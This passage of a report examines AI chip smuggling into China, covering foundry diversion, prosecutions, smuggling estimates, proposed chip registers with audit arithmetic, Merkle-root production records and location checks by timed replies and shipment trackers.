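A false customer can also enter the record much earlier, at the foundry. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, reportedly found a die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese AI accelerator. Huawei was on the US Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with goods covered by US export rules, and TSMC had stopped supplying the company in 2020.

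According to press reports at the time, the die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, which denied any dealings with Huawei. The United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, the same month the stricter duties for foundries took effect. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, citing government officials, reported that TSMC had made more than two million such dies and that Huawei had them.

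On this account, the physical records were in order. TSMC could have known the lot, wafer and position of every die and still been wrong about whom it was for. Its customer vetting failed, and no one discovered the problem until a laboratory examined a finished Huawei product.

### Chips that may never have moved

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, leased Chinese companies access to Nvidia chips, which might not have involved a false record. Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* says that the Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed broke US export rules, and that the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in late November 2026. An Entity List entry is an administrative decision, not a court finding of wrongdoing.

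Public accounts do not establish whether Megaspeed's chips are where its invoices place them. If they are, the labels, customs forms and location records could all be accurate, and an inspector in the data centre would find nothing missing, while a company in China uses the chips over the internet. If some of the chips have left, the case is closer to the Supermicro one.

### Where the prosecutions stand

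On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five US prosecutions. It reported guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but did not match each outcome to a defendant. The table gives the last known status of the people in the cases above, and none of the entries is based on a jury verdict.

| Case | Guilty plea | Contested or untried | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
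| Supermicro-linked servers | Sun | Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large | Liaw due in court on 3 May 2027; Sun's sentencing on 8 September 2027 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Hsu and Hao Global | Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty | Gong and Yuan awaiting a jury trial in early 2026; Hsu's sentencing due on 18 February 2026 |
| Alabama case | Unconfirmed | Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | Indictment, November 2025 |
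| Orders through Thailand | Unconfirmed | English, Kelly and Zheng | Criminal complaints, March 2026 |
| Earthmade | None at the time of arrest | Lui | Arrest, 1 October 2026 |
| Taiwan's B300 servers | Unconfirmed | Nine defendants | Indictment, August 2026 |

The government had until June 2026 to decide on formal charges over the orders through Thailand (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). In a separate case, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in June 2026 for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

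### How many chips

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China, so every total is an estimate. The best-known comes from a 2025 report by Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between about 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of about 140,000. They relied on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals.

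Estimates based on known deals vary widely because the analyst has to guess what share of the trade those deals represent. Deals covering 20,000 chips would imply a total of 40,000 if reporters and investigators have found half of the trade, but 200,000 if they have found a tenth. Better reporting on those deals hardly narrows the range.

One large case can also shift the total. The 232 servers in English's order cost $266,330 each. At that price, the alleged $2.5 billion in purchases would have bought about 9,400 servers, or 75,000 chips at eight to a server. That is over half of the central estimate for 2024, although the alleged purchases ran over two years. The real number is probably lower, because servers with newer chips cost more and prosecutors have not said that every server went to China. An estimate made before March 2026 could have included the case only as part of the guess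 about undiscovered deals.

*NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that US officials believe smugglers have moved 115,000 chips or more. The officials may have counted different years from the think tank, or only the cases they knew about, so their figure does not necessarily confirm the think tank's.

Estimates also differ because some people count chips and others count the baseboards or servers that hold them. The Wire China reports that the Atlanta shipment contained 32 baseboards, while Covering Katy News reports 32 chips. A baseboard holds up to eight GPUs, so the shipment could have contained as many as 256 GPUs. The Justice Department says English's April 2024 order was for 500 servers, while CRN says it was for 500 GPUs, which is also a difference of up to eightfold.

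Some figures also combine attempted exports with actual deliveries. The $160 million in the Gatekeeper case covers what Hsu and others exported or tried to export, while prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. The rules have changed too, since Washington decided in December 2025 to allow sales to China of the H200, one of the two models Hsu had smuggled. An estimate would be in the millions of chips if it included the dies TSMC made for Huawei, but estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips leave those out, along with any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

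Trade statistics are of little use for measuring smuggling. Inquisitr reports that Nvidia recorded $104 billion in revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72 per cent on the year before. A subsidiary can record revenue from chips that never enter the country, so the figure is neither evidence of smuggling nor a limit on it.

### Nvidia's case that diversion hardly matters

Nvidia disputes that diversion is a serious problem. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the idea that chips were reaching China from other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. After the Supermicro indictment, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren questioned whether he had misled lawmakers.

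Nvidia's main argument is that building data centres from smuggled products is impractical. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", because data centres are huge, complex systems and Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products. Nvidia also says that China's military has plenty of domestic chips and no reason to depend on American ones.

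Nvidia's argument is partly persuasive. An operator who can't get replacement parts or technical help will lose chips faster, and the problem grows with the size of the cluster. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, agrees that schemes like Gatekeeper, which involved around 7,000 chips, are unlikely to supply the most advanced AI development, which needs clusters of a hundred thousand chips or more. But he adds that chips in these quantities may still go to research institutions or military users, who run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia's argument does not cover those users, and it does not account for the willingness of buyers in China to pay tens of millions of dollars for unsupported hardware.

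Hsu's plea refuted the claim that no diversion takes place, and Sun's is further evidence against it. It is harder to say whether the total is negligible. Reuters reported early in 2026 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. If so, at least one leading developer found a way around the lack of support, but the report relies on a single unnamed senior US official.

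US officials and Nvidia also disagree over what the company could have noticed. According to Dent, the officials pointed to OBON, a Thai buyer that lacked the data-centre capacity for the chips it had ordered. Nvidia denies that this was a warning sign, and companies do sometimes order hardware before the building is ready. Still, comparing an order with the buyer's floor space and power supply would have taken little effort, and false labels would not have affected the result.

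## What would a register of AI chips contain, and who would keep it?

Most designs for a register of AI chips were made with rules on AI training in mind more than smuggling. Some therefore try to cover every large group of chips in the world, while others only track sales. All are proposals, and they differ most over which chips to list and who should keep the list.

### What the designs would record

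*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to check that nobody has used large numbers of data-centre chips to train a model in breach of agreed rules. Chips would store occasional traces of their work, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for traces of a forbidden run. Inspectors can draw a fair sample only from a complete list, so the scheme needs a "chip owner directory". To build it, monitors would count what each advanced plant produces and follow the wafers to the companies that cut and package them. The last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. When a chip reached its final owner, the directory's keeper would record its identifier under that owner's name, and would update the entry if the owner resold or damaged the chip.

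*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the full report behind the Cambridge summary, focuses on trade. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of a cutting-edge chip destined for an AI supercomputer. Auditors would check the ledger to find diverted chips and decide who was liable. The report treats how to mark individual chips cheaply as an open question, although the serial numbers and keys in Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already solve much of this problem.

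Adam Jones's proposed Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database (OHGOOD), which the Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page lists among related proposals, focuses more on everyday commerce. It would be an international non-profit. Buyer and seller would both confirm a sale, because a seller acting alone could claim to have passed on chips that are still in its warehouse. Companies would declare their real owners when they opened an account, to stop people from hiding behind shell companies. OHGOOD would also record rentals, since the company using a chip often rents it from a cloud provider.

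*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, assesses a national register for the United States. Chip vendors would register high-end chips with BIS, and American companies would report transfers, as they already do for certain defence goods. To track sales between two foreign companies, the US government would have to expand the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. A company that failed to report could lose access to American suppliers. Cheng considered requiring special security hardware on the chips but thought it would be difficult to implement and could probably be bypassed.

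The most detailed text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress towards such AI, and they acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. However, a government with more modest aims could borrow their accounting rules. Each country would submit a register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them.

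| Design | Main data | Chips covered | Duty on transfer | Keeper | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Identifier, owner | Data-centre AI chips | Update the entry after resale or damage | International consortium of governments | Random physical inspections |
| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Transfers | Cutting-edge chips for AI supercomputers | Producers, sellers and resellers report | An unspecified international body | Audits of the ledger |
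| OHGOOD | Identifier, owner, renter | Chips useful for high-risk training | Both parties confirm, for example within 7 days | International non-profit, with national regulators | Random samples, with deposits at stake |
| Convergence Analysis | Identifier, transfers | High-end AI chips | Companies report, including abroad if the rule expands | BIS | BIS enforcement |
| Scher and colleagues | Location, type, quantity, identifiers, connections | Groups above 16 H100-equivalents | 14 days' notice and prior approval | Governments, reporting to an international body | On-site and challenge inspections |

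A register could require notice before a transfer or a report afterwards. If owners have a week to report a transfer, a smuggler can move the chips to another country before anyone expects an entry. Requiring prior approval gives inspectors a chance to watch the move, but every ordinary sale must then wait for an official's decision.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible in under a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also calls a register feasible in the near term, and compares it to the accounts that countries keep of nuclear material. These ratings are plausible for the database and the reporting duty, but getting accurate entries from people who don't want to supply them will probably take longer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025)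 allows for this by starting with a register of the most advanced chips and adding random audits and location checks later.

### Where to draw the line

A register can include chips based on their type or on how much computing power an owner has in one place. Scher and colleagues use computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, which has a total processing performance of 15,824. Any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, or a total processing performance of 253,184, would have to be registered and kept in a monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other, or work together on one task.

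The limit of 16 is a compromise. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would take about 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the treaty requires approval for a training run, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which it bans one. An owner who stayed below the limit could therefore do small experiments but would find a forbidden run impractical. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. A lower limit would cover more owners, and the drafters already expect a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce.

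The limit is in units of capacity, so fewer chips are needed to reach it as chips improve. Each GPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system has a capacity of 140,000, or about 8.8 H100-equivalents, so two of them would exceed the limit. This is right if the aim is to limit training, but a university department with a single modern server would have to register. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on foreign data centres starts at 12 million, or roughly 750 H100s, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*. That is about 47 times the treaty's limit.

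*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests registering data centres by their electricity use, perhaps starting at one megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s. This would include buildings that contain no AI chips but could hold them later. It would also mean registering thousands or tens of thousands of sites, most of them unrelated to AI.

### Who would keep the record

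The chip's maker is the obvious first choice to keep the register, because it already knows who bought the chip. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes Nvidia's new tracking requirement for some foreign cloud providers, which would give the company a continuing record of where some chips are. But Nvidia would be reporting on its own customers, and it has argued for years that diversion hardly matters, so a regulator would have good reason to want its own copy of the record and the power to check it. Nvidia's record would also leave out every other company's chips.

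A national agency such as BIS has legal powers that a company lacks. Cheng argued in 2024 that registering chips at manufacture would be simple, because Nvidia and AMD had over 95 per cent of the market and the agency would need to deal with only two or three vendors. Cheng was less optimistic about funding. A president could order BIS to create the register, but BIS was short of money and the president generally needs Congress to provide more. Cheng also expected substantial resistance from allies worried about American surveillance if Washington demanded reports on sales between foreign companies.

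An international keeper would be easier for rival governments to accept. Shavit's model for one is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites on behalf of its member states. Under the draft treaty, governments would compile their own registers and an international technical body would check them, subject to a veto by the United States or China. This division makes sense because a national government can search a warehouse and prosecute its owner, which an international agency usually cannot. The weakness is that a government could hide chips from its own register. Scher and colleagues accept that checking declared chips would not give enough assurance, so they also rely on intelligence gathering and on challenge inspections, which one country can request at a site in another.

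*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a lighter arrangement in which chip plants and suppliers would report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body, which would carry out regular and surprise audits. The body would not control exports, but governments could use its data to refuse licences to exporters with suspicious reporting patterns. Total volumes are easier to collect than a history of every chip, but the body could use them only to tell that chips were missing, not which ones.

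### What an audit can find

Shavit estimated how many inspectors a worldwide scheme would need, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ operations. The inspectors would aim for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run within 30 days of its end.

Spread over a month, such a run would occupy about 1,270 chips, or one in 7,860. Suppose the inspectors pick chips at random, and that a chip used in the run has a 95 per cent chance of holding a recent trace of it. To have a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, they need to examine enough chips to expect 2.3 hits on average:

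2.3 × 7,860 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 19,000 chips a month

That is about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the scheme needs about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Detecting a forbidden run one-tenth as large would take ten times as many inspections.

Checking the register itself takes far less work. If 1 per cent of its entries are false, 300 random inspections have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, however long the register is. But an auditor who picks entries from the register cannot pick a chip that nobody entered. Auditors therefore also need to choose machines on the data-centre floor and look them up, and to arrive at short notice. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits because an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment away beforehand. An owner could also borrow chips for the day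 to stand in for missing ones.

OHGOOD would give owners a financial reason to keep their entries accurate. A chip's producer would pay a refundable deposit of perhaps 5 per cent, which the register's keeper would return in five yearly instalments to whoever owned the chip. On a $40,000 chip, that is $2,000, or $400 a year. This is too little to deter someone smuggling millions of dollars' worth of chips, but the keeper could contact any owner who left an instalment unclaimed. A front company could keep claiming for chips it no longer had, unless each claim required a signature from the chip's device key.

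### Counting the chips that are missing

With production, location and scrapping records, the keeper can work out how many chips are unaccounted for:

unaccounted = made − located − proven scrapped

Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000,000 chips of some model, inspectors and owners have located 930,000, and 40,000 are certified as destroyed. Then 30,000 chips, or 3 per cent, are unaccounted for. But each of the three counts has some error, and all the errors carry over into the much smaller remainder.

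| Quantity (invented) | Count | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 1,000,000 | ±1%, or 10,000 |
| Located | 930,000 | ±2%, or 18,600 |
| Proven scrapped | 40,000 | ±10%, or 4,000 |
| Unaccounted | 30,000 | ±21,500 if the errors are independent |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares, √(10,000² + 18,600² + 4,000²), or about 21,500. The true number of missing chips could therefore be anywhere between about 8,500 and 51,500. If all three errors were in the same direction, the range would run from below zero to 62,600. The largest contribution comes from the 2 per cent error in the located chips, although that error seems small for an inventory covering many countries.

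The production figure is wrong if a plant under-reports, or if one clerk counts dies and another counts finished packages that hold two dies each. The number of located chips is too high if owners leave old entries in place after a sale, or if they count virtual devices as chips. The scrapping figure is too low if owners throw away broken boards without paperwork, so some of the 30,000 may be in landfill, although nobody can prove it. The draft treaty would treat broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and would ban the resale of their parts without permission. This removes the temptation to report good chips as scrap, but it requires supervising every disposal.

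Unlike random errors, a smuggler's deliberate errors always aim to make missing chips look present. In the alleged Supermicro-linked scheme, the manufacturer's auditors recorded 2,107 servers that prosecutors say were replicas. If each server was recorded as holding eight GPUs, a register would have wrongly shown 16,856 chips as located. In the invented example, that would have made 46,856 missing chips look like 30,000, and a wider margin of error would not have helped anyone know where to look.

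Records of individual chips are much better than totals for finding missing chips. If an inventory counts 500 chips twice while another 500 are missing, the totals still match. If each chip has an identifier, the keeper can see which 500 are duplicated and which 500 are absent, and can ask the last recorded holder of each. The keeper then compares lists instead of totals, and the main uncertainty is whether the entries are true.

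Without a register, outsiders have to estimate all these quantities. The research organisation Epoch AI does so for the whole world. According to its *Methodology*, it infers how many chips Nvidia has shipped from Nvidia's revenue and estimated chip prices, then checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from a residual category. According to its *Changelog* (2026), this had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent.

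That mistake alone was larger than the same organisation's median estimate of smuggling, which is 660,000 H100-equivalents sent into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026). The smuggling estimate was not made by subtracting one total from another, so the mistake did not distort it. But a mistake of that size shows why nobody could find smuggled chips by subtracting today's totals. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a different estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled in 2024 and 2025, counted as chips rather than H100-equivalents.

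A register would work better if buyer and seller both confirmed each transfer, because the two records for each chip could be compared. Customs data already allow a similar comparison for trade between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch's researchers consider the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it is not proof, because customs offices can also classify goods differently or disagree about where a shipment came from.

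### A fingerprint of the foundry's list

The production figure in this accounting is only as reliable as the foundry's records. nacicankaya worries that an insider could alter them, for example to remove evidence that a smuggled chip existed. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about the company's 2-nanometre process. Someone with that kind of access might also be able to edit the records. The proposed safeguard is for TSMC to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list of chip IDs while keeping the list itself secret.

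The fingerprint would come from a Merkle tree, which uses a hash function. This is a calculation that turns any record into a short string of characters, its hash. The same record always gives the same hash, any change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards or find two records with the same hash. Suppose TSMC has made four chips, A, B, C and D:

1. TSMC hashes each chip's record, giving a, b, c and d.
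2. It joins a and b and hashes the result, giving ab. It does the same with c and d, giving cd.
3. It joins ab and cd and hashes them, giving a single value called the root.
4. It publishes the root and nothing else.

To check later whether chip C was on the list, an inspector gets C's record and the two hashes d and ab from TSMC. The inspector hashes the record to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, C was on the list when TSMC published the root. The inspector does not see the records of A, B or D. The method stays practical for long lists because each doubling of the list adds only one hash, so TSMC would provide 24 hashes for a list of ten million chips.

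If someone later deletes D or changes its lot number, the root that TSMC calculates from the altered list will not match the published one. This is the main benefit, and it depends on publishing early, because a root that TSMC publishes before any dispute is more credible than one it produces after a government has accused it of hiding chips.

Chip IDs follow a predictable pattern of lot, wafer and position, so an outsider who obtained a few hashes could guess likely IDs, hash them and look for a match. TSMC could prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it. It could also publish a new root for each batch without disclosing the batch's size, as nacicankaya suggests, so that competitors learn little about its output.

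A matching root does not prove that the original list was complete. If TSMC had left ten thousand chips off the list, it would still match the root. nacicankaya considers this far-fetched, because someone would have had to plan secret production before governments had much reason to want it, and pressure TSMC without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. That argument is reasonable for past production but weaker for future batches, since a government that wants secret chips would now know what to leave off the list.

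The fingerprint also does not show where a chip went, which nacicankaya calls the harder question. It would not have exposed the TSMC dies that reportedly reached Huawei under another customer's name. It does provide a dependable starting figure for the accounting, at almost no cost.

### Chips a register could miss

At first, the largest gap in a register would be chips sold before it began. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without suitable security features and some perhaps impossible to find. The total is now in the millions. Supporters can reply that old chips soon make up a small share of the world's computing power, because new chips are more numerous and faster. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that growth continued, chips sold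 before a register began would make up 40 per cent of all computing power ever sold after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three.

Older chips would make up a shrinking share of the total, but they would still work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world's stock, which implies about 20 million worldwide. If 1 per cent of those stayed off the register, 200,000 H100-equivalents would be unrecorded, enough for a very large training cluster. The register would therefore have to cover existing chips as well as new ones. The draft treaty would have governments reconstruct existing holdings from compulsory reports and distributors' sales records, which is easier for chips held by large cloud companies than for chips sold by a dealer that has since closed.

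False customers would enter the register through resale. When Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo, it said that the end user was in the United States. A registrar would have accepted that claim, as Lenovo did. But the register would also have listed Hao Global as the holder of 60 boards, and the company would have had to produce them at the next audit or name someone who confirmed receiving them. A register cannot stop a determined liar from making a first purchase, but it makes a second one harder. How much harder depends on how soon the audit comes, since Hao Global ordered 300 more boards within months.

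Most designers want to leave small owners alone. Shavit would exempt individuals as long as they buy only a small fraction of data-centre chips. Scher and colleagues would ask governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips, because they expect few to remain once the large clusters are on the register. A smuggler could exploit either exemption by splitting one order among many small buyers. OHGOOD handles this better by requiring retailers to record each sale to a small buyer, with an order number, before the chip leaves the register. A large operator who later bought that chip would have to put it back on the register, and auditors would check retailers that sold unusually many chips this way.

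Designers can also make a chip that falls just below a threshold, as Nvidia did for the Chinese market with the RTX 4090D. A register that lists chips by model would miss such a product. A limit on total capacity handles it better. If a new chip scored 4,700, just below the main export threshold of 4,800, an operator with 54 of them in one building would have a total of 253,800 and would exceed the draft treaty's limit. But if nobody had recorded the sales, the register's keeper would depend on the operator to declare the chips. The safest combination is to record sales of chips well below the limit and impose duties only on owners who exceed it, although this means collecting more data about people who have done nothing wrong.

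Some AI chips are never sold. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and rents out computing time on them. Epoch AI estimates that its TPUs had a capacity of almost 4 million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the world's AI computing power. A register that began with the vendor's first sale, as in Cheng's plan, could omit them. They still come out of a foundry and a packaging plant, so the register could include them by making its first entry there. The number of companies involved would remain small.

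Even a register that works well raises objections about privacy and commercial secrecy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says that governments should address how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse chip records before creating any register. It also points out that governments already collect sensitive transaction records. American businesses, for example, must report cash receipts above $10,000. Since companies buy most data-centre chips, a register limited to those chips would hold little information about private individuals.

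Companies have more to lose from disclosure. *AI Model Registries* (2024) notes that AI developers gain a competitive advantage from keeping their hardware private and may resist laws that require them to disclose it. A list of a developer's chips would show competitors how large a model it could train, and a list of locations would help thieves and foreign spies. Jones would make the OHGOOD register public by default, which seems unrealistic for military sites and unnecessary for most others. Governments could publish each large owner's total, which Epoch AI already estimates, and keep the locations confidential. An owner could also keep its own list, publish only a Merkle root, and open individual entries to inspectors on request. The register's keeper would know less between inspections, but no single database would hold every owner's chip counts and locations.

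Chips from manufacturers that do not take part would be the hardest to register. Chinese customers owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad. Huawei had by then overtaken Nvidia as their main supplier, and The Standard reports that Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres are now close to zero. A register run by the United States and its allies would not include Huawei's chips unless a participating foundry had made them.

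This hardly affects export control, which concerns chips that leave the United States or fall under its rules, but it would be a serious defect for an international limit on training. Supporters reply that nobody can easily build an advanced chip plant in secret, because other countries can track sales of the lithography machines that print circuits on wafers. Scher and colleagues also propose stopping production at unmonitored plants and normally refusing to supply chips and equipment to countries outside the treaty. These measures could slow the construction of new plants, but they would not reveal how many chips existing Chinese plants produce. Only China could supply that figure, and other governments would want to check it inside the plants.

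## How can anyone check where a sold chip is?

A register entry that places a chip in Malaysia is only as reliable as the last person who updated it. To check it from another country, an official needs evidence of the chip's location that does not depend on the owner's honesty. Several research groups favour sending the chip a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply cannot have come from far away.

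### Timing a chip's reply

AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) describes how this would work. Companies or regulators would set up landmark servers, trusted computers at known places, in data centres around the world. Each check would have four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key, as it does in attestation, and returns the signature.
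3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to the expected chip.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip that should be in Singapore answers a server there in 8 milliseconds. No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel there and back, so the chip is at most 300 × 8 ÷ 2 = 1,200 km away. That rules out Guangzhou, about 2,600 km from Singapore, and Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, about 2,000 km away. Any reply faster than about 13 milliseconds would rule out both. One fast reply is enough, even if the server has to try a hundred times to get it, because delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

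Without the signature, any computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider signing keys vulnerable to someone with physical access, and propose recognising each GPU by its hardware characteristics. This method has so far worked in small tests.

The 8-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 1,200 km of Singapore, a circle that includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta. More landmark servers can narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside every server's circle. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 450 km of that city. This circle lies entirely within the first, so the Singapore reply adds nothing. The nearest server usually narrows the area most.

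The verifier could get a smaller circle by assuming a slower signal. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, according to the post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, which would put the same chip within 800 km. Ordinary connections are slower still, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. An example in the post assumes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, which would reduce the distance to 133 km. But only the 1,200 km limit follows from physics. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that a technically advanced adversary could return replies faster than a verifier expects. If the verifier relied on typical internet speeds, a distant chip could then seem close. Using the speed of light in a vacuum removes this risk but makes the circle larger.

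The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to calculate its signature, and each millisecond of that adds 150 km to the limit. If signing took 20 milliseconds, the measurement would show only that a chip in the same building as the server was within 3,000 km, and Guangzhou would again be inside the circle. The server's operator can safely subtract some of this time only if they know the least time the chip needs to sign.

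Timed replies can show that a chip is not across a nearby border only if they are very fast. A server 900 km from the border can rule out the far side only if the reply takes less than 6 milliseconds. At the slow network speed used in the post, a signal can travel only 100 km and back in that time, so a trusted server would have to be within 100 km of the chip. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would need the reply in less than a millisecond. Timed replies are therefore far better for showing that a chip in South Africa is not in China than for showing the same of a chip in northern Vietnam.

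AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers could provide good accuracy worldwide. But according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that such a system could locate a chip to within about 20 km, even in the best conditions. This would often be too coarse to tell a data centre in Singapore from one in Johor, across the strait in Malaysia.

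Showing that a chip is outside a restricted country is most of what export control needs, and it is simpler than finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world. IAPS lists several unsolved problems with the harder task and recommends adding the simpler check to chips as soon as possible.

### Slow replies and silent chips

A slow reply reveals little about where a chip is. If the chip takes 40 milliseconds to answer the Singapore server, it could be anywhere within 6,000 km, a range that includes both Singapore and Beijing. The delay could come from network congestion or an indirect cable route, or the owner could have added it to hide the chip's location. But adding delay cannot produce the fast reply that would show the chip is in the right place.

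Regulators can still learn from a change in a chip's response time. If a chip that has answered in 8 milliseconds for months starts taking 40, someone may have moved it, though IAPS points out that the data centre may have changed its connection instead. According to AI Frontiers, deliberate delay would tend to produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. A slower response or a suspiciously wide range is a good reason to ask the owner a question, but weak evidence in court.

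A chip that is switched off, in storage or offline cannot reply, so timed replies show little during shipping and warehousing, as Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. This is a serious gap because investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A landmark server can detect the diversion only later, when the chip has failed to come online where it should have.

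The longer a chip goes without answering location checks, the more likely it is to have been smuggled. In an invented example, a country has 10,000 chips on record, and smugglers have taken 200 of them, which never answer. In any one week, 10 per cent of the other 9,800 are also silent because they are spares or under repair. That makes 1,180 silent chips, of which 17 per cent are smuggled. Three months later, perhaps only 1 per cent of the legitimate chips are still silent, so 67 per cent of the 298 silent chips are smuggled. A rule should therefore give owners a deadline for bringing chips online or explaining why they haven't. It should also treat a hundred silent chips from one buyer differently from a hundred scattered among many buyers.

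### Satellites, statements and hidden trackers

Satellite positioning is much more precise, and IAPS puts its accuracy at about 3 to 100 metres in most cases. But satellite signals often cannot get through data-centre walls. The device also calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust the signals the device received, which IAPS says someone can fake for as little as $200. Locating a chip from nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi routers can be accurate to 50 to 500 metres in cities, but it also relies on insecure signals and would usually require an extra antenna.

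Inventory software lists the GPUs in a data centre and reports their condition, information that honest operators want anyway. Because the reports pass through the owner's computers, they are not independent evidence unless each chip signs its own entry.

The cheapest check is a sworn written statement in which the owner declares where the chips are, or a buyer declares where they will go. Tommy Shad English signed a certificate that his servers were not destined for China, and prosecutors allege that they were. A statement doesn't prevent lying, but it identifies a person to hold responsible, and a false one can be evidence that the person knew about the deception.

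Trackers can follow chips during shipping, a stage that timed replies miss. In August 2025 Reuters, citing two people with direct knowledge of the practice, reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments of advanced chips they considered at high risk of diversion to China (Reason, *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, 2025). Outlook Business' *US Embeds Location Trackers in AI Chip Shipments to Curb Illegal Diversions* reports that trackers were in shipments from Dell and Super Micro, and that BIS, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and Homeland Security Investigations were involved.

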